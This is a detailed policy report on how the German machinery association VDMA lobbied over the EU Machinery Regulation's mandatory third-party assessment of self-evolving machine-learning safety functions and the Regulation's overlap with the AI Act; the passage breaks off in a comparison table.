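# VDMA's lobbying on the AI rules in the EU Machinery Regulation

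## Who is VDMA, and what does the Machinery Regulation require of machines that use AI?

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets the safety rules for machinery sold in the EU. It replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. Under both laws, most manufacturers check their own machines against the rules before selling them. Under the Regulation, this is no longer enough for a few products, including machines that depend on certain kinds of machine learning to keep people safe, and an independent organisation must take part in the assessment. VDMA, the German-based association of machinery and plant makers, opposed this requirement while legislators were drafting it. It later lobbied against the overlap between the Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

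VDMA's online profile, *Shaping tomorrow's mechanical and plant engineering together*, lists 3,600 mainly medium-sized member companies and more than 500 employees. Small and medium-sized firms make up over 80% of the membership, which extends beyond Germany to Austria, the Benelux countries, Italy and Poland, according to VDMA's position paper on EU product law, *Ein vertrauenswürdiges, fein abgestimmtes System* (2025). VDMA has its head office in Frankfurt and other offices in Berlin and Brussels, the last of which it describes as a bridge between business and politics. Its EU Transparency Register number is 9765362691-45. In its German lobby register entry, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), VDMA reported lobbying costs of about €4.7 million for 2024, lobbying staff equivalent to 16 full-time employees, and 117 named people who lobby for it. The entry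 lists 112 legislative projects, from residence permits for skilled workers to fluorinated gases, so the €4.7 million is not what VDMA spent on machinery rules alone. VDMA's members care who assesses a machine because self-assessment lets them bring new and made-to-order machines to market quickly. VDMA names self-assessment as one of three things on which the success of EU product law depends.

### From legal requirement to CE marking

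EU product law states what a product must achieve but leaves out most of the engineering. For machinery, Annex III of the Regulation sets out these "essential health and safety requirements". For instance, a fault in the hardware of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, and moving parts must not start up while an operator can reach them. Harmonised standards describe how to build a control system that meets these requirements. They are technical specifications that European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC draft at the Commission's request.

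The consolidated Machinery Directive (European Union, 2019) defines a harmonised standard as "non-binding", and under the Regulation too a manufacturer may choose another technical solution and justify it in the technical file. But once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a machine built to that standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without such a standard, the manufacturer has to show from scratch that the machine meets those requirements.

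Standards take about six years in all, based on average times for 2024 in an evaluation of the EU's standardisation law that VDMA cites: 1.7 years to agree a request, 3.2 years to deliver the standard and 1.2 years to publish its reference. If the standards bodies refuse a request or miss the deadline, the Commission may under certain conditions adopt "common specifications", which have the same legal effect.

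The manufacturer must then carry out a risk assessment, draw up technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the machine meets the requirements. After that it affixes the CE marking and draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the machine. It must keep the documents available to the authorities for at least ten years. These can include source code, which an authority may demand if it cannot check compliance without it.

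In the simplest form of conformity assessment, the manufacturer does all this alone. The law calls this internal production control, or Module A, and the trade calls it self-assessment. The alternative is third-party assessment, which involves a notified body, an independent testing or certification organisation designated by a member state. The recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, say that self-assessment is the starting point because the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and is best placed to judge them. They also call for a stricter procedure where a category of machinery carries a higher risk. The manufacturer remains responsible for the product even under the stricter procedure.

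### The old rule for dangerous machines

The first Machinery Directive dates from 1989, and the current one has applied since 29 December 2009, according to the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024). Annex IV of the current directive lists the more dangerous machines and some protective devices, about 25 types according to *Machinery Directive*, a guide by the consultancy Conformance.

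A manufacturer may assess an Annex IV machine itself if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and the manufacturer follows them in full. If no such standard exists, or the design departs from it, the manufacturer has to bring in a notified body, either for a type examination or for full quality assurance. In a type examination, the manufacturer hands over the technical file and a sample machine. The notified body identifies which elements follow the standards, then inspects and tests the rest to see whether they still satisfy the law. Under full quality assurance, set out in Annex X of the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system.

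So under the Directive no type of machine is permanently barred from self-assessment. A good enough standard opens the door.

### The new list

The Regulation keeps that option for some products and removes it for others. Its Annex I, which replaces Annex IV, has two parts, and Article 25 sets a different procedure for each. Manufacturers self-assess machines listed in neither part, as they do most machines now.

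Part B keeps the old rule. Its nineteen categories include circular saws, hand-fed planing machines, metal presses with manual loading, portable chainsaws and devices that lift people more than three metres. Protective devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions are also on the list, and both matter for automation. A manufacturer may still assess a Part B product alone if it builds the product to harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body must take part in the assessment.

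Part A allows no self-assessment at all, whatever standards exist. The European Parliament, in its summary of the law, describes third-party assessment as compulsory for the six categories there. Four of them are conventional:

1. removable mechanical transmission devices, such as the shaft that carries power from a tractor to the implement behind it, including their guards
2. the guards for such devices
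3. vehicle servicing lifts
4. portable cartridge-operated fixing tools and other impact machinery

The last two items concern machine learning. Item 5 covers safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and that ensure safety functions. Item 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind, if nobody has placed those systems on the market independently. This machinery falls under Part A "in respect only of those systems".

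A packaging machine might have a built-in learning vision system that halts its arm when a person comes near. If the vision system counts as self-evolving, a notified body must assess it. The machine's maker may still assess the rest of the machine without a notified body, as long as it falls into no other category of Annex I. If the maker instead buys the vision system from a supplier who sells it as a separate product, item 5 applies and the supplier must go to the notified body. According to the regulation's recitals, the machine does not need a second certification merely because it contains a component that has already passed one.

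Both items depend on the word "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define and whose scope is disputed. The recitals exclude only software that cannot learn or evolve and that merely executes certain automated functions. VDMA does not contest the basic reading. In the talk *Regulierte Intelligenz*, VDMA policy officer Gorenflos López (2025) told machinery safety specialists that items 5 and 6 require a third party.

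Legislators put these systems in Part A, the strict part, because of four characteristics listed in the recitals, "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", which might considerably increase both the probability and the severity of harm. Annex IV, by contrast, listed products because of what they were for, how people might misuse them or how critical their protective function was. A camera that detects people near a press belongs in Part B if its software is fixed and in Part A if its behaviour evolves, although the job and the possible injury are the same.

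The placement need not be permanent. Under Article 6 a category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent potential risk and at least one of four further conditions holds:

- harmonised standards or common specifications for the relevant requirements are lacking
- similar serious accidents keep recurring because of risks that remain after protective measures
- manufacturers repeatedly misapply the standards, and market surveillance has not cured the problem
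- there is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology

The first and last conditions fit machine learning best. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, reported in August that harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation were not yet available. The Commission can move a category from one part to the other by delegated act, a binding measure that Parliament or the Council can block. On the wording of Article 6, the case for Part A would weaken if good standards appeared and risk assessment methods matured. Until the Commission acts, however, a notified body would still be required, and a new standard would only make its work easier.

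### Software as a safety component

The difference between items 5 and 6 comes from the Regulation's definition of a safety component. Article 3 defines it as a physical or digital component, including software, that is designed to fulfil a safety function and is placed on the market independently. A safety function is a protective function whose failure could increase a risk. The component's failure or malfunction must also endanger people, and the machine must be able to work without it or with a normal component in its place.

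A learning system that a manufacturer develops for its own machine, and never sells separately, therefore falls outside the definition even if lives depend on it. Without item 6 such a system would have escaped the rule in item 5. (The AI Act has its own, broader definition.)

The explicit mention of software is new. Annex II, an indicative list of safety components, has separate entries for "software ensuring safety functions" and for self-evolving components, but only the self-evolving components appear in Part A of Annex I. Ordinary safety software sold on its own is a safety component and must meet the requirements, but it needs a notified body only if it belongs to a Part B category, such as logic units, and no suitable standard covers it.

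### Three routes through a notified body

A manufacturer with a Part A product may choose among three procedures in Article 25(2).

**Modules B and C** combine a type examination with production control. The notified body examines the technical design and a specimen of the product, and certifies the type. The manufacturer then ensures on its own that every unit matches the certified type. This suits series production because one examination covers the whole series.

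Under **Module H** (full quality assurance), the notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality system rather than the product. It approves the system for design, production, final inspection and testing, and keeps it under surveillance. A firm that often brings out new designs may prefer this route, though it has to maintain a system that passes the audits.

**Module G**, unit verification, covers a single machine. The notified body examines and tests the unit that the customer will receive. This may be the natural choice for a maker of one-off plant, but a single sale has to cover the cost.

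In all three cases, the notified body's identification number follows the CE marking. The Regulation also requires notified bodies to take the needs of small and medium-sized enterprises into account when setting fees. This matters in the machinery sector, where about 98% of companies are small or medium-sized, according to an estimate in the recitals.

### What a machine that learns must be able to do

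A notified body approves a machine before it is sold, but a system that keeps learning may behave differently a year later. Annex III addresses this first through the risk assessment, in which the manufacturer has to consider hazards that might arise during the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, so far as they are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in that assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and the Regulation expressly extends this ban to the learning phase. The machine may still learn, but the manufacturer has to keep that learning within these limits.

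Further requirements apply to the control systems of machines that have self-evolving behaviour or logic and operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Where software ensures a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
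- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.

The records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A separate rule for all machinery requires a log of safety software versions uploaded after the sale that runs for five years after each upload. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must also respond to people appropriately and communicate its planned actions to the operator in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why".

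These provisions cover more machines than items 5 and 6, because they apply whether or not the learning part ensures a safety function. A robot may need no notified body if it learns more efficient paths while a conventional fixed-logic system keeps people out of its way. Its manufacturer must still ensure that the robot stays within its movement space and can be corrected.

A company that changes a machine after its sale can also take on the manufacturer's obligations, including a new conformity assessment for the affected machinery. This happens when the company makes a "substantial modification", meaning a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that the machine needs new guards or certain other protective measures. The rule does not cover evolution that the manufacturer planned for, which gives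 manufacturers another reason to describe that evolution carefully at the outset.

### Dates

Parliament and the Council informally agreed on the text on 15 December 2022, according to European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery*. Parliament approved it on 18 April 2023 and the Council on 22 May. They signed the Regulation on 14 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 29 June.

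The Machinery Regulation entered into force on 19 July 2023, but most of its provisions, including Article 25 and Annex III, apply only from 20 January 2027. The rules on notified bodies have applied since 20 January 2024 so that member states could designate these bodies in time. The July 2026 amendment, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, left Annex I and Article 25 unchanged but obliges the Commission to add further AI requirements to Annex III. Products placed on the market under the Machinery Directive before 20 January 2027 may stay on the market, and type-examination certificates issued under the Directive remain valid until they expire.

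## Why did VDMA oppose mandatory third-party assessment, and what came of it?

The rule on self-evolving safety functions is what remains of a much broader plan. On 21 April 2021, the same day it proposed the AI Act, the Commission proposed ending self-assessment for every machine on its list of dangerous machinery, whatever standards the manufacturer followed. VDMA objected to the whole plan, and most of its arguments were about machinery in general, so they are stronger for saws and presses than for machines that learn.

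### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission's 2021 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2021) 202) called the machines on the list "high-risk machinery products". Their manufacturers could choose between type examination and full quality assurance, both of which involve a notified body. Manufacturers of unlisted machinery could still assess it themselves.

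The list had 25 entries, 23 of them from Annex IV of the Machinery Directive. The new ones were entry 24, "software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems", and entry 25, machinery with embedded AI systems that ensure safety functions. As worded, entry 24 also covered conventional safety software, although the Commission's reasons concerned only AI.

The Commission gave those reasons in recital 45. The recital lists the same four characteristics of AI that the final law cites, including data dependency and opacity, but does not explain how each leads to harm. For example, a system trained on incomplete data may fail to recognise a person in an unusual posture, and if the system is opaque, people may not notice the weakness before an accident.

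In the recital, the Commission also argued that there was little data on how AI-based safety software performs because the market for it was still very small. Elsewhere in the proposal, it listed among the problems to solve whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before selling a product. This doubt matters because the case for self-assessment rests on the manufacturer knowing its own machine best.

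The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) traces the concern to a February 2020 Commission report on AI, connected devices and robotics, which found gaps in the Directive. The Commission compared four options, from no change to the one it chose, which combined less paperwork with stricter safety rules. It rejected an option that would only have cut burdens because it expected that this would not reduce the number of unsafe products.

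The case for ending self-assessment of the older categories was weaker. Respondents to the public consultation gave mixed answers when asked whether self-assessment of listed machines caused safety concerns. Doubts also came from outside industry. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, brings together employers, workers, public authorities, accident insurers and the standards institute DIN. Its *Briefing zum Kommissionsvorschlag für eine Verordnung (EU) über Maschinenprodukte* (2021) criticised the list for copying Annex IV apart from the AI entries, and found the impact assessment's justification inadequate.

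### Slower innovation and the burden on small firms

VDMA's robotics division objected in a joint statement with the International Federation of Robotics, EUnited Robotics and REInvest Robotics. The four organisations warned that compulsory certification would slow innovation and put European companies at a disadvantage, especially small firms and startups, according to *Proposed new European laws will cause 'severe damage' to industry* in Robotics and Automation News. Patrick Schwarzkopf, managing director of VDMA Robotics + Automation, said it would "discourage the use of AI". He was also a director of EUnited Robotics, so the four organisations were not entirely independent of one another.

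They asked legislators to rely on the manufacturer's own declaration under both the machinery law and the AI Act. VDMA was milder in its 2021 factsheet on the AI Act, *Vorschlag für ein EU-KI-Gesetz*. It supported an EU legal framework for AI but wanted a slimmer one.

The robotics groups gave no figures for cost or delay, but the European industry federation Orgalim did. Its *Machinery Proposal* (2021) disputes the impact assessment's estimate that certification costs about 1% of a machine's price, because the estimate leaves out staff, logistics, planning and waiting time. Orgalim put the extra lead time at 10 to 15 weeks or more, and the cost of a type examination in some sectors at €10,000 to €40,000. It said the cost could reach 5% to 40% of the product's value for equipment tailored to one customer.

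Orgalim is an interested party and gave no source for these figures, which concern listed machinery in general and not AI. The point about tailored equipment is still sound, because a manufacturer cannot spread the cost of one examination over a series. To address the concern about small firms, the Commission required notified bodies to reduce their fees for them. Lower fees do not shorten the wait, and a firm that sells seasonal machines may lose more from a ten-week delay than from the fee.

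The notified body's share of the delay is harder to estimate for AI. A company that wants to use a learning system to protect people has to show that the system works, whoever reviews the evidence. If it cannot yet show this, self-assessment would save time only by letting the company accept weaker evidence.

VDMA later added an argument about skilled labour. Its 2025 position paper on EU product law, *A Trusted System, Finely Tuned*, put Germany's shortage of workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at more than 150,000. VDMA argued that an engineer who checks other companies' products for a notified body is not available to develop new ones or work for the authorities that look for unsafe products on the market. It pointed out that legislators directly control the demand for such assessors by allowing or excluding self-assessment.

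This is a fair argument against certifying every circular saw, but it is weaker for AI safety functions, which would occupy few engineers if the market is anywhere near as small as the Commission described. VDMA's footnote gives a shortage of nearly 350,000 in January 2023, so the shortage had more than halved by the time of the paper.

### Are certified machines any safer?

Orgalim also said no data showed that self-assessed machines on the list caused more accidents than certified ones, or complied less often with the law. A week earlier, DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for the digital industry, had published a joint industry statement that made the same point about safety.

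This is a serious objection for the conventional machines. The Commission wanted to change a system in use since the 1990s, so the burden was on the Commission to show that the system was failing.

The objection is much weaker for AI. Hardly anyone was selling AI-based safety functions, so a lack of accidents would be little evidence that manufacturers could assess them safely. The good record of self-assessment also comes from machines with established standards, which the Directive required before manufacturers could self-assess listed machines. Learning safety functions had no such standards. If legislators had kept the AI entries on the list and applied the Directive's old rule to them, manufacturers would still have needed a notified body. The industry stood to lose only the prospect of self-assessing these functions once standards arrived.

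Orgalim feared that standards would suffer because companies' experts would have little reason to help write them if following a standard no longer spared a company assessment by a notified body. That would be a real loss in a sector for which the Commission counted 1,112 harmonised standards. But standards would keep some of their value under compulsory certification, because manufacturers and notified bodies could still use them to decide what to test and what result is good enough. VDMA warned that notified bodies may reach widely different verdicts on AI while standards are missing.

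### Can a notified body judge a machine that learns?

According to Orgalim, manufacturers had found that notified bodies often struggle to assess the risks of new technologies such as AI. VDMA's 2025 paper likewise describes AI as a field with few notified bodies and limited knowledge. German occupational safety specialists have explained why hiring more assessors would not be enough.

*Sichere Maschinen mit – oder trotz – künstlicher Intelligenz* (2021) is a paper by Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues at KAN and the federal occupational safety institute BAuA. It explains that traditional methods assume random faults occur only in hardware, while software fails only because of systematic errors, such as a programming mistake. Most machine learning does not fit this assumption. The training data contain only some of the inputs a system may meet, so nobody can rule out a wrong decision on an unfamiliar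 one. A system that keeps learning in use may also pick up a faulty strategy after it has passed its tests. Its designers often cannot satisfactorily explain its behaviour, even afterwards.

Mattiuzzo and colleagues' main example is a driverless transport vehicle that works in a marked but unfenced area. In one version, the vehicle learns better routes, while protective sensors and a conventionally programmed speed control prevent collisions. The article concludes that this version can comply with the law because its risk can still be assessed with existing methods. In the other version, machine learning also adjusts the speed, using a method that nobody can interpret and that keeps learning during operation. Mattiuzzo and colleagues judged this version incompatible with the Directive and applied the same standard to the future Regulation.

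They did not reject all AI in safety functions. For example, a die-casting plant might use a decision tree, a simple, readable model, to detect sensor faults and stop the plant. If the model no longer changes after training, developers can check it with recognised methods.

Four years later, Beckers (2025) concluded in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* that classical methods still cannot provide a rigorous safety proof for AI systems. The article appeared in the journal of DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers. Very small changes in conditions can alter a system's decision, and nobody can test every situation. Standards for AI were still in development. For the time being, Beckers recommended AI as an assistance function, such as an extra warning on a machine that is already safe enough without it.

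A notified body has no better method of proof than the manufacturer, since both work with the same standards, as Orgalim noted. But it can be more independent. A manufacturer that has spent years on a learning system has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour. Under the Commission's proposal, a notified body could not base its assessors' pay on the number or results of their assessments, and it had to withhold the certificate if a product did not meet the requirements.

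A notified body's independence is also limited, because the manufacturer chooses it. Orgalim said that the competence of these bodies varies considerably, so a company might look for a lenient one. Still, the difficulty of proving that a learning safety function is safe seems a better argument for an outside check than for self-assessment, though a certificate for such a function would provide less assurance than one for a press. A careful notified body would probably have to refuse to certify a vehicle like the one in the second example.

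Mattiuzzo and colleagues listed what would have to change before such a vehicle could comply. Its developers would need a recognised procedure for building the software and a way to verify that it is as reliable as the safety function requires. After each learning step, a check would have to confirm that the vehicle still stays within the limits set in the risk assessment. Researchers and standards committees would have to do this work regardless of who signs the assessment.

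### Enforcement instead of certification

The robotics groups also wanted better enforcement of the existing rules. In the Robotics and Automation News report, Esben Østergaard, head of REInvest Robotics and founder of the robot maker Universal Robots, called the Directive's approach sufficient and said, "The problem is with governance." VDMA made a similar case under its own name in 2025, when it described the slow and inconsistent response to dangerous products as a critical weakness and called for a central EU market surveillance authority.

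Both systems need enforcement, and Orgalim pointed out that authorities have also found faults in certified machines. But market surveillance mostly begins after the sale, when people may already be working next to the machine. An inspector who examines a learning safety function faces the same problem of proof as a notified body.

VDMA accepts compulsory third-party assessment in some cases. Companies that repeatedly sell unsafe products should, in its words, "lose the privilege of using Module A" and have to go to a notified body. It also suggested this as one possible penalty for companies that deliberately name a nonexistent EU representative.

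VDMA would base the need for an outside assessment on a company's record, whereas the Commission based it on the technology. VDMA's position fits its general view that the procedure should match the risk. VDMA also concedes that an outside assessment adds something when a manufacturer's own assessment can't be relied on. But a company's record is of little help with a new technology, because no company has one yet, and a company gets a bad record only after its unsafe machines have reached customers.

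### From the proposal to the deal

VDMA had allies in the German states. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, asked the federal government to defend the Directive's rule on self-assessment of listed machines in its opinion of 17 September 2021 (*Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates über Maschinenprodukte*). It also wanted to drop the "high-risk" label, because the law allows only machines whose risks the manufacturer has eliminated or reduced as far as the state of the art permits.

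The draft report of the European Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection already proposed keeping self-declaration, according to Robotics and Automation News, and the robotics groups welcomed this in their statement. The Danish MEP Karen Melchior went further on 10 November 2021. One proposal in Parltrack's *73 Amendments of Karen MELCHIOR related to 2021/0105(COD)* (2021) adds self-assessment to the options for every listed machine, with no condition about standards. Another would have removed machines from entry 25 if their AI systems had already gone through a conformity assessment. The final law avoids double certification in a similar way. By May 2022 the committee had drafted compromise amendments, and seven political groups jointly proposed the one on the law's scope, according to the text published by the European Parliament (2022).

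In the Council, where the member states negotiate, France held the presidency in early 2022. Its draft of 25 February split the list into Parts A and B and restored self-assessment for Part B. The Council of the EU's *Machinery Regulation* (2022) collects comments on this draft from eight governments, several of which wanted to go further:

- Sweden wanted to keep the Directive's rule for the whole list.
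- Italy suggested abolishing Part A, because self-assessment based on harmonised standards had worked well for many years. It also objected that metal presses were still in Part A.
- Finland had seen no justification for putting chainsaws, presses and several other conventional machines there.
- The Czech Republic leaned the other way and wanted to move logic units for safety functions into Part A, since the safety of the whole machine depends on them.

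The governments argued mainly about the wording of the AI entries. The French draft replaced "AI systems" with components that have "fully or partially evolving behaviour or logic". Denmark objected that this created a second definition of AI beside the one in the AI Act, and suggested rewording the entry or leaving it out until the AI Act was ready. The Czech Republic found the new phrase misleading. Italy wanted to narrow it to "self-evolving" components that make their own decisions. The final law uses "self-evolving" but omits the condition about decisions, and it adds that the behaviour must use machine learning approaches.

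Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal on 15 December 2022. It left six categories under compulsory third-party assessment, as KAN's *The EU Machinery Regulation* (2023) reported. The negotiators also deleted the references to the future AI Act, because talks on that law looked likely to drag on and they did not want to delay the machinery law.

Self-assessment thus survived for 19 of the 23 conventional categories, but not for self-evolving safety functions.

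| | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Final Regulation, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment of listed machinery | Never | Allowed for the 19 categories in Part B if suitable standards or common specifications cover all requirements; never for the six in Part A |
| Safety software sold separately that always needs a notified body | All software that ensures safety functions, including AI | Only self-evolving components that use machine learning |
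| AI built into a machine | Entry covers the machine | Entry covers only the embedded system |
| Routes through a notified body | Type examination with production control, or full quality assurance | The same two, plus unit verification for single machines |
| Test for the strictest treatment | Risk to health, judged by probability and severity of harm | Serious inherent potential risk and at least one of four further conditions |
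| Time between entry into force and application | 30 months | 42 months |

The changes to the conventional categories match what VDMA wanted, but the Bundesrat, several governments and other industry associations had asked for much the same. None of the sources cited here records VDMA's reaction to the deal. VDMA was evidently dissatisfied with EU product law as a whole, because in 2025 it called for a "conformity assessment simplification" omnibus, a package of amendments that would let manufacturers assess more products themselves under laws already in force.

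## Which AI systems were caught, and how were the two laws meant to work together?

Negotiators had deleted the references to the AI Act from the Machinery Regulation, but legislators connected the two laws when they adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act's strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A machine's AI could become high-risk because the Machinery Regulation required a notified body to assess it, so manufacturers of products under item 5 or 6 of the Regulation's Annex I faced a second set of duties under the AI Act.

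### From a notified body to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. The system is meant to be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's own Annex I, or it is itself such a product.
2. The product must undergo third-party assessment under the listed law before it goes on the market or into service.

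The AI Act's Annex I named the old Machinery Directive, but references to the Directive count as references to the Regulation that replaces it. Items 5 and 6 meet both conditions. A learning safety component sold separately is a product under the Machinery Regulation, and a learning system inside a machine is a safety component of that machine under the AI Act. Both need assessment by a notified body. The Commission confirmed this link in April 2025 to its machinery expert group, which includes governments, industry, trade unions and notified bodies, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

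Gorenflos López listed the resulting duties for machinery safety specialists. The manufacturer needs risk and quality management systems, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Companies that use the machine must, for example, keep the logs for at least six months and tell workers about the system before using it.

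Under the original timetable, Article 6(1) of the AI Act would have applied from 2 August 2027, about six months after the Machinery Regulation. In between, a notified body would have assessed a self-learning safety function under the machinery rules alone.

### Two definitions of a safety component

The AI Act's original definition of a safety component was much wider than the Machinery Regulation's. A component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangered people's health and safety or property. Unlike the Machinery Regulation, the Act did not require that the maker sell the component separately or that the machine be able to run without it.

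The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this definition as independent of those in the product laws, so a manufacturer may not use the machinery definition to decide whether its AI is high-risk. One example is a system that chooses where a farm machine sprays chemicals. Its purpose may be to save chemicals, but it could hurt someone standing nearby if it fails to take account of them. It may therefore be a safety component under the AI Act, although nobody designed it to protect people.

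In its November 2025 paper, VDMA cited the two definitions as an example of poor coordination between EU laws. It warned that the difference leaves manufacturers and assessment bodies unsure how to classify AI in machines. VDMA proposed that legislators should have to use a recital to justify any departure from established definitions or provisions.

The complaint is fair, but the wide definition did not make every such system high-risk, because the product also had to require third-party assessment. If the sprayer is not on the Machinery Regulation's list and its AI performs no safety function, its maker can assess it without a third party, and the AI is not high-risk. The definition mattered more for machines on the list, such as a hand-loaded metal press with AI that adjusts its speed.

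### One assessment for both laws

Legislators put machinery in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I. The high-risk requirements applied directly to Section A products, but manufacturers were to show compliance through the procedure in the product's own law. (The Digital Omnibus on AI has since taken machinery out of Section A, as Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* reports.) Four provisions were meant to prevent duplicate work:

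- **Article 8(2)** let a manufacturer add the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation to what the machinery law already required. One technical file could then contain both the stopping distances of a robot arm and a description of the data used to train its camera.
- **Article 9(10)** let it combine the AI Act's risk management with existing risk management procedures.
- **Article 17(3)** did the same for quality management. This was most useful to companies on the full quality assurance route, which already need an approved quality system.
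- **Article 43(3)** made the AI Act's requirements part of the machinery assessment, so that one notified body could check both.

At the April 2025 meeting, Ireland asked whether manufacturers would need separate notified bodies for machinery and AI, but the Commission could not yet give a definite answer. The notified bodies' coordination group settled the question in guidance that the expert group endorsed that November. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), a machinery body that covers items 5 and 6 may check the AI Act's requirements without becoming a full notified body under that Act. But it must meet some of the Act's conditions for such bodies, including those on independence and competence.

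These provisions combined the procedures but left two sets of requirements, which manufacturers still had to compare. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related software decisions to remain available for a year, while the AI Act has its own rules on what to log and requires logs to be kept for at least six months. The European Commission was therefore too optimistic when it concluded in the draft guidelines that the provisions avoid "any possible duplication of compliance efforts".

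Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contained high-risk AI could do this only if it also followed standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This did not affect items 5 and 6, which never allow self-assessment, but it could greatly affect Part B products, such as presses and devices that detect people, because the AI standards were not ready. Gorenflos López reported in September 2025 that most were due between July and December 2026 and would probably be at least a year late.

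### Could a Part B product be high-risk?

The restriction affected Part B products only if their AI counted as high-risk. Part B manufacturers need a notified body only when they do not fully apply suitable standards, so it is unclear whether their products "must" undergo third-party assessment. In April 2025 the European Commission left this question open because the answer could affect other product laws.

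In draft guidelines published for consultation on 19 May 2026, the European Commission said that a product's AI can still count as high-risk when the manufacturer is allowed to assess the product itself, provided it applies harmonised standards. The Commission reasoned that legislators set this condition because they consider ordinary self-assessment insufficient for these products, and it treated the condition as equivalent to third-party assessment. It added that a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not determine how risky its AI is. It also cited a recital in the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, under which a toy's AI remains high-risk even if the manufacturer can avoid a notified body by using standards.

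For the AI Act as first adopted, the Commission's reading seems the better one because of the restriction in Article 43(3). That restriction applies to high-risk products whose manufacturers can avoid a notified body by following standards. If the option to self-assess were enough to keep a product's AI out of the high-risk category, the restriction would have nothing to apply to. The obvious objection to the Commission's reading is that a company that may lawfully assess its own press does not have to undergo third-party assessment. The toy recital is weak support for the reading, since it belongs to a later law on a different product.

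The AI Act would have been costly for VDMA's members. AI that adjusts a press's speed would be high-risk if its failure could injure the operator, even if the AI never learns after leaving the factory. Until the AI standards were available, the manufacturer would need a notified body, although the machinery rules alone would let the manufacturer assess the press. Legislators had restored self-assessment for presses in 2022, and the AI Act would in effect have removed it again for presses with such AI.

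### What does "self-evolving" mean?

For machines outside the list, whether the AI rules apply depends mostly on the undefined phrase "self-evolving behaviour". Recital 55 of the Machinery Regulation excludes only software that cannot learn or evolve and merely carries out certain automated functions.

Gorenflos López asked the audience to think like a lawyer about this recital. The two "extremes" are the excluded software and software that can learn and evolve, and whose automated functions have no finite definition. Many grades are conceivable between them, and the slide suggested, with a question mark, that official guidance might settle where they belong.

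Most machine learning in use today falls between the two. Developers train a neural network on examples, then freeze its internal parameters before the product is sold. A frozen network no longer learns, but its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers, argued at the April 2025 meeting that "self-evolving" means only AI that keeps learning after it goes into service. CEMA said that legislators would have written "AI" if they had meant all AI. It also said it was "nonsense" to send even the most basic deterministic AI system to a notified body.

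The testing company Intertek took the opposite view in *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), arguing that a trained model counts as self-evolving even if it is frozen, because its behaviour emerged from learning and can be hard to predict. It acknowledged that only a small subset of AI applications keep learning during operation. CEMA's reading would therefore limit items 5 and 6 to few products, while Intertek's would extend them to almost every safety function based on machine learning. Intertek sells certification and would gain from the wider reading, while CEMA's members would save money under the narrower one.

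The wording supports CEMA's reading. If every trained model were self-evolving, the phrase "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough on its own. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, which makes little sense for a model that never changes. But Intertek's reading fits the law's purpose better, because two of the reasons legislators gave for strict treatment, data dependency and opacity, also apply to frozen networks.

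At the meeting, the European Commission offered a different test, under which a system is an AI-powered safety feature if the machine's action or reaction is not predictable. CEMA had already accepted that notified bodies should assess machine-learning systems whose own decisions nobody can predict, so the two sides were closer than they first appeared. But "predictable" is also ambiguous. A frozen network normally gives the same answer to the same image, yet its developers may be unable to say in advance how it will classify a new image.

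### A camera under both readings

A neural network might monitor a robot's work area through a camera and stop the robot when a person approaches. If the robot itself is not on the Machinery Regulation's list, how the two laws apply depends on which reading is right, whether the network is frozen, and who sells the camera.

| | Only systems that learn in use count (CEMA) | Any trained model counts (Intertek) |
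|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, camera sold separately | Part B: self-assessment if suitable standards cover all requirements, otherwise a notified body | Item 5: notified body |
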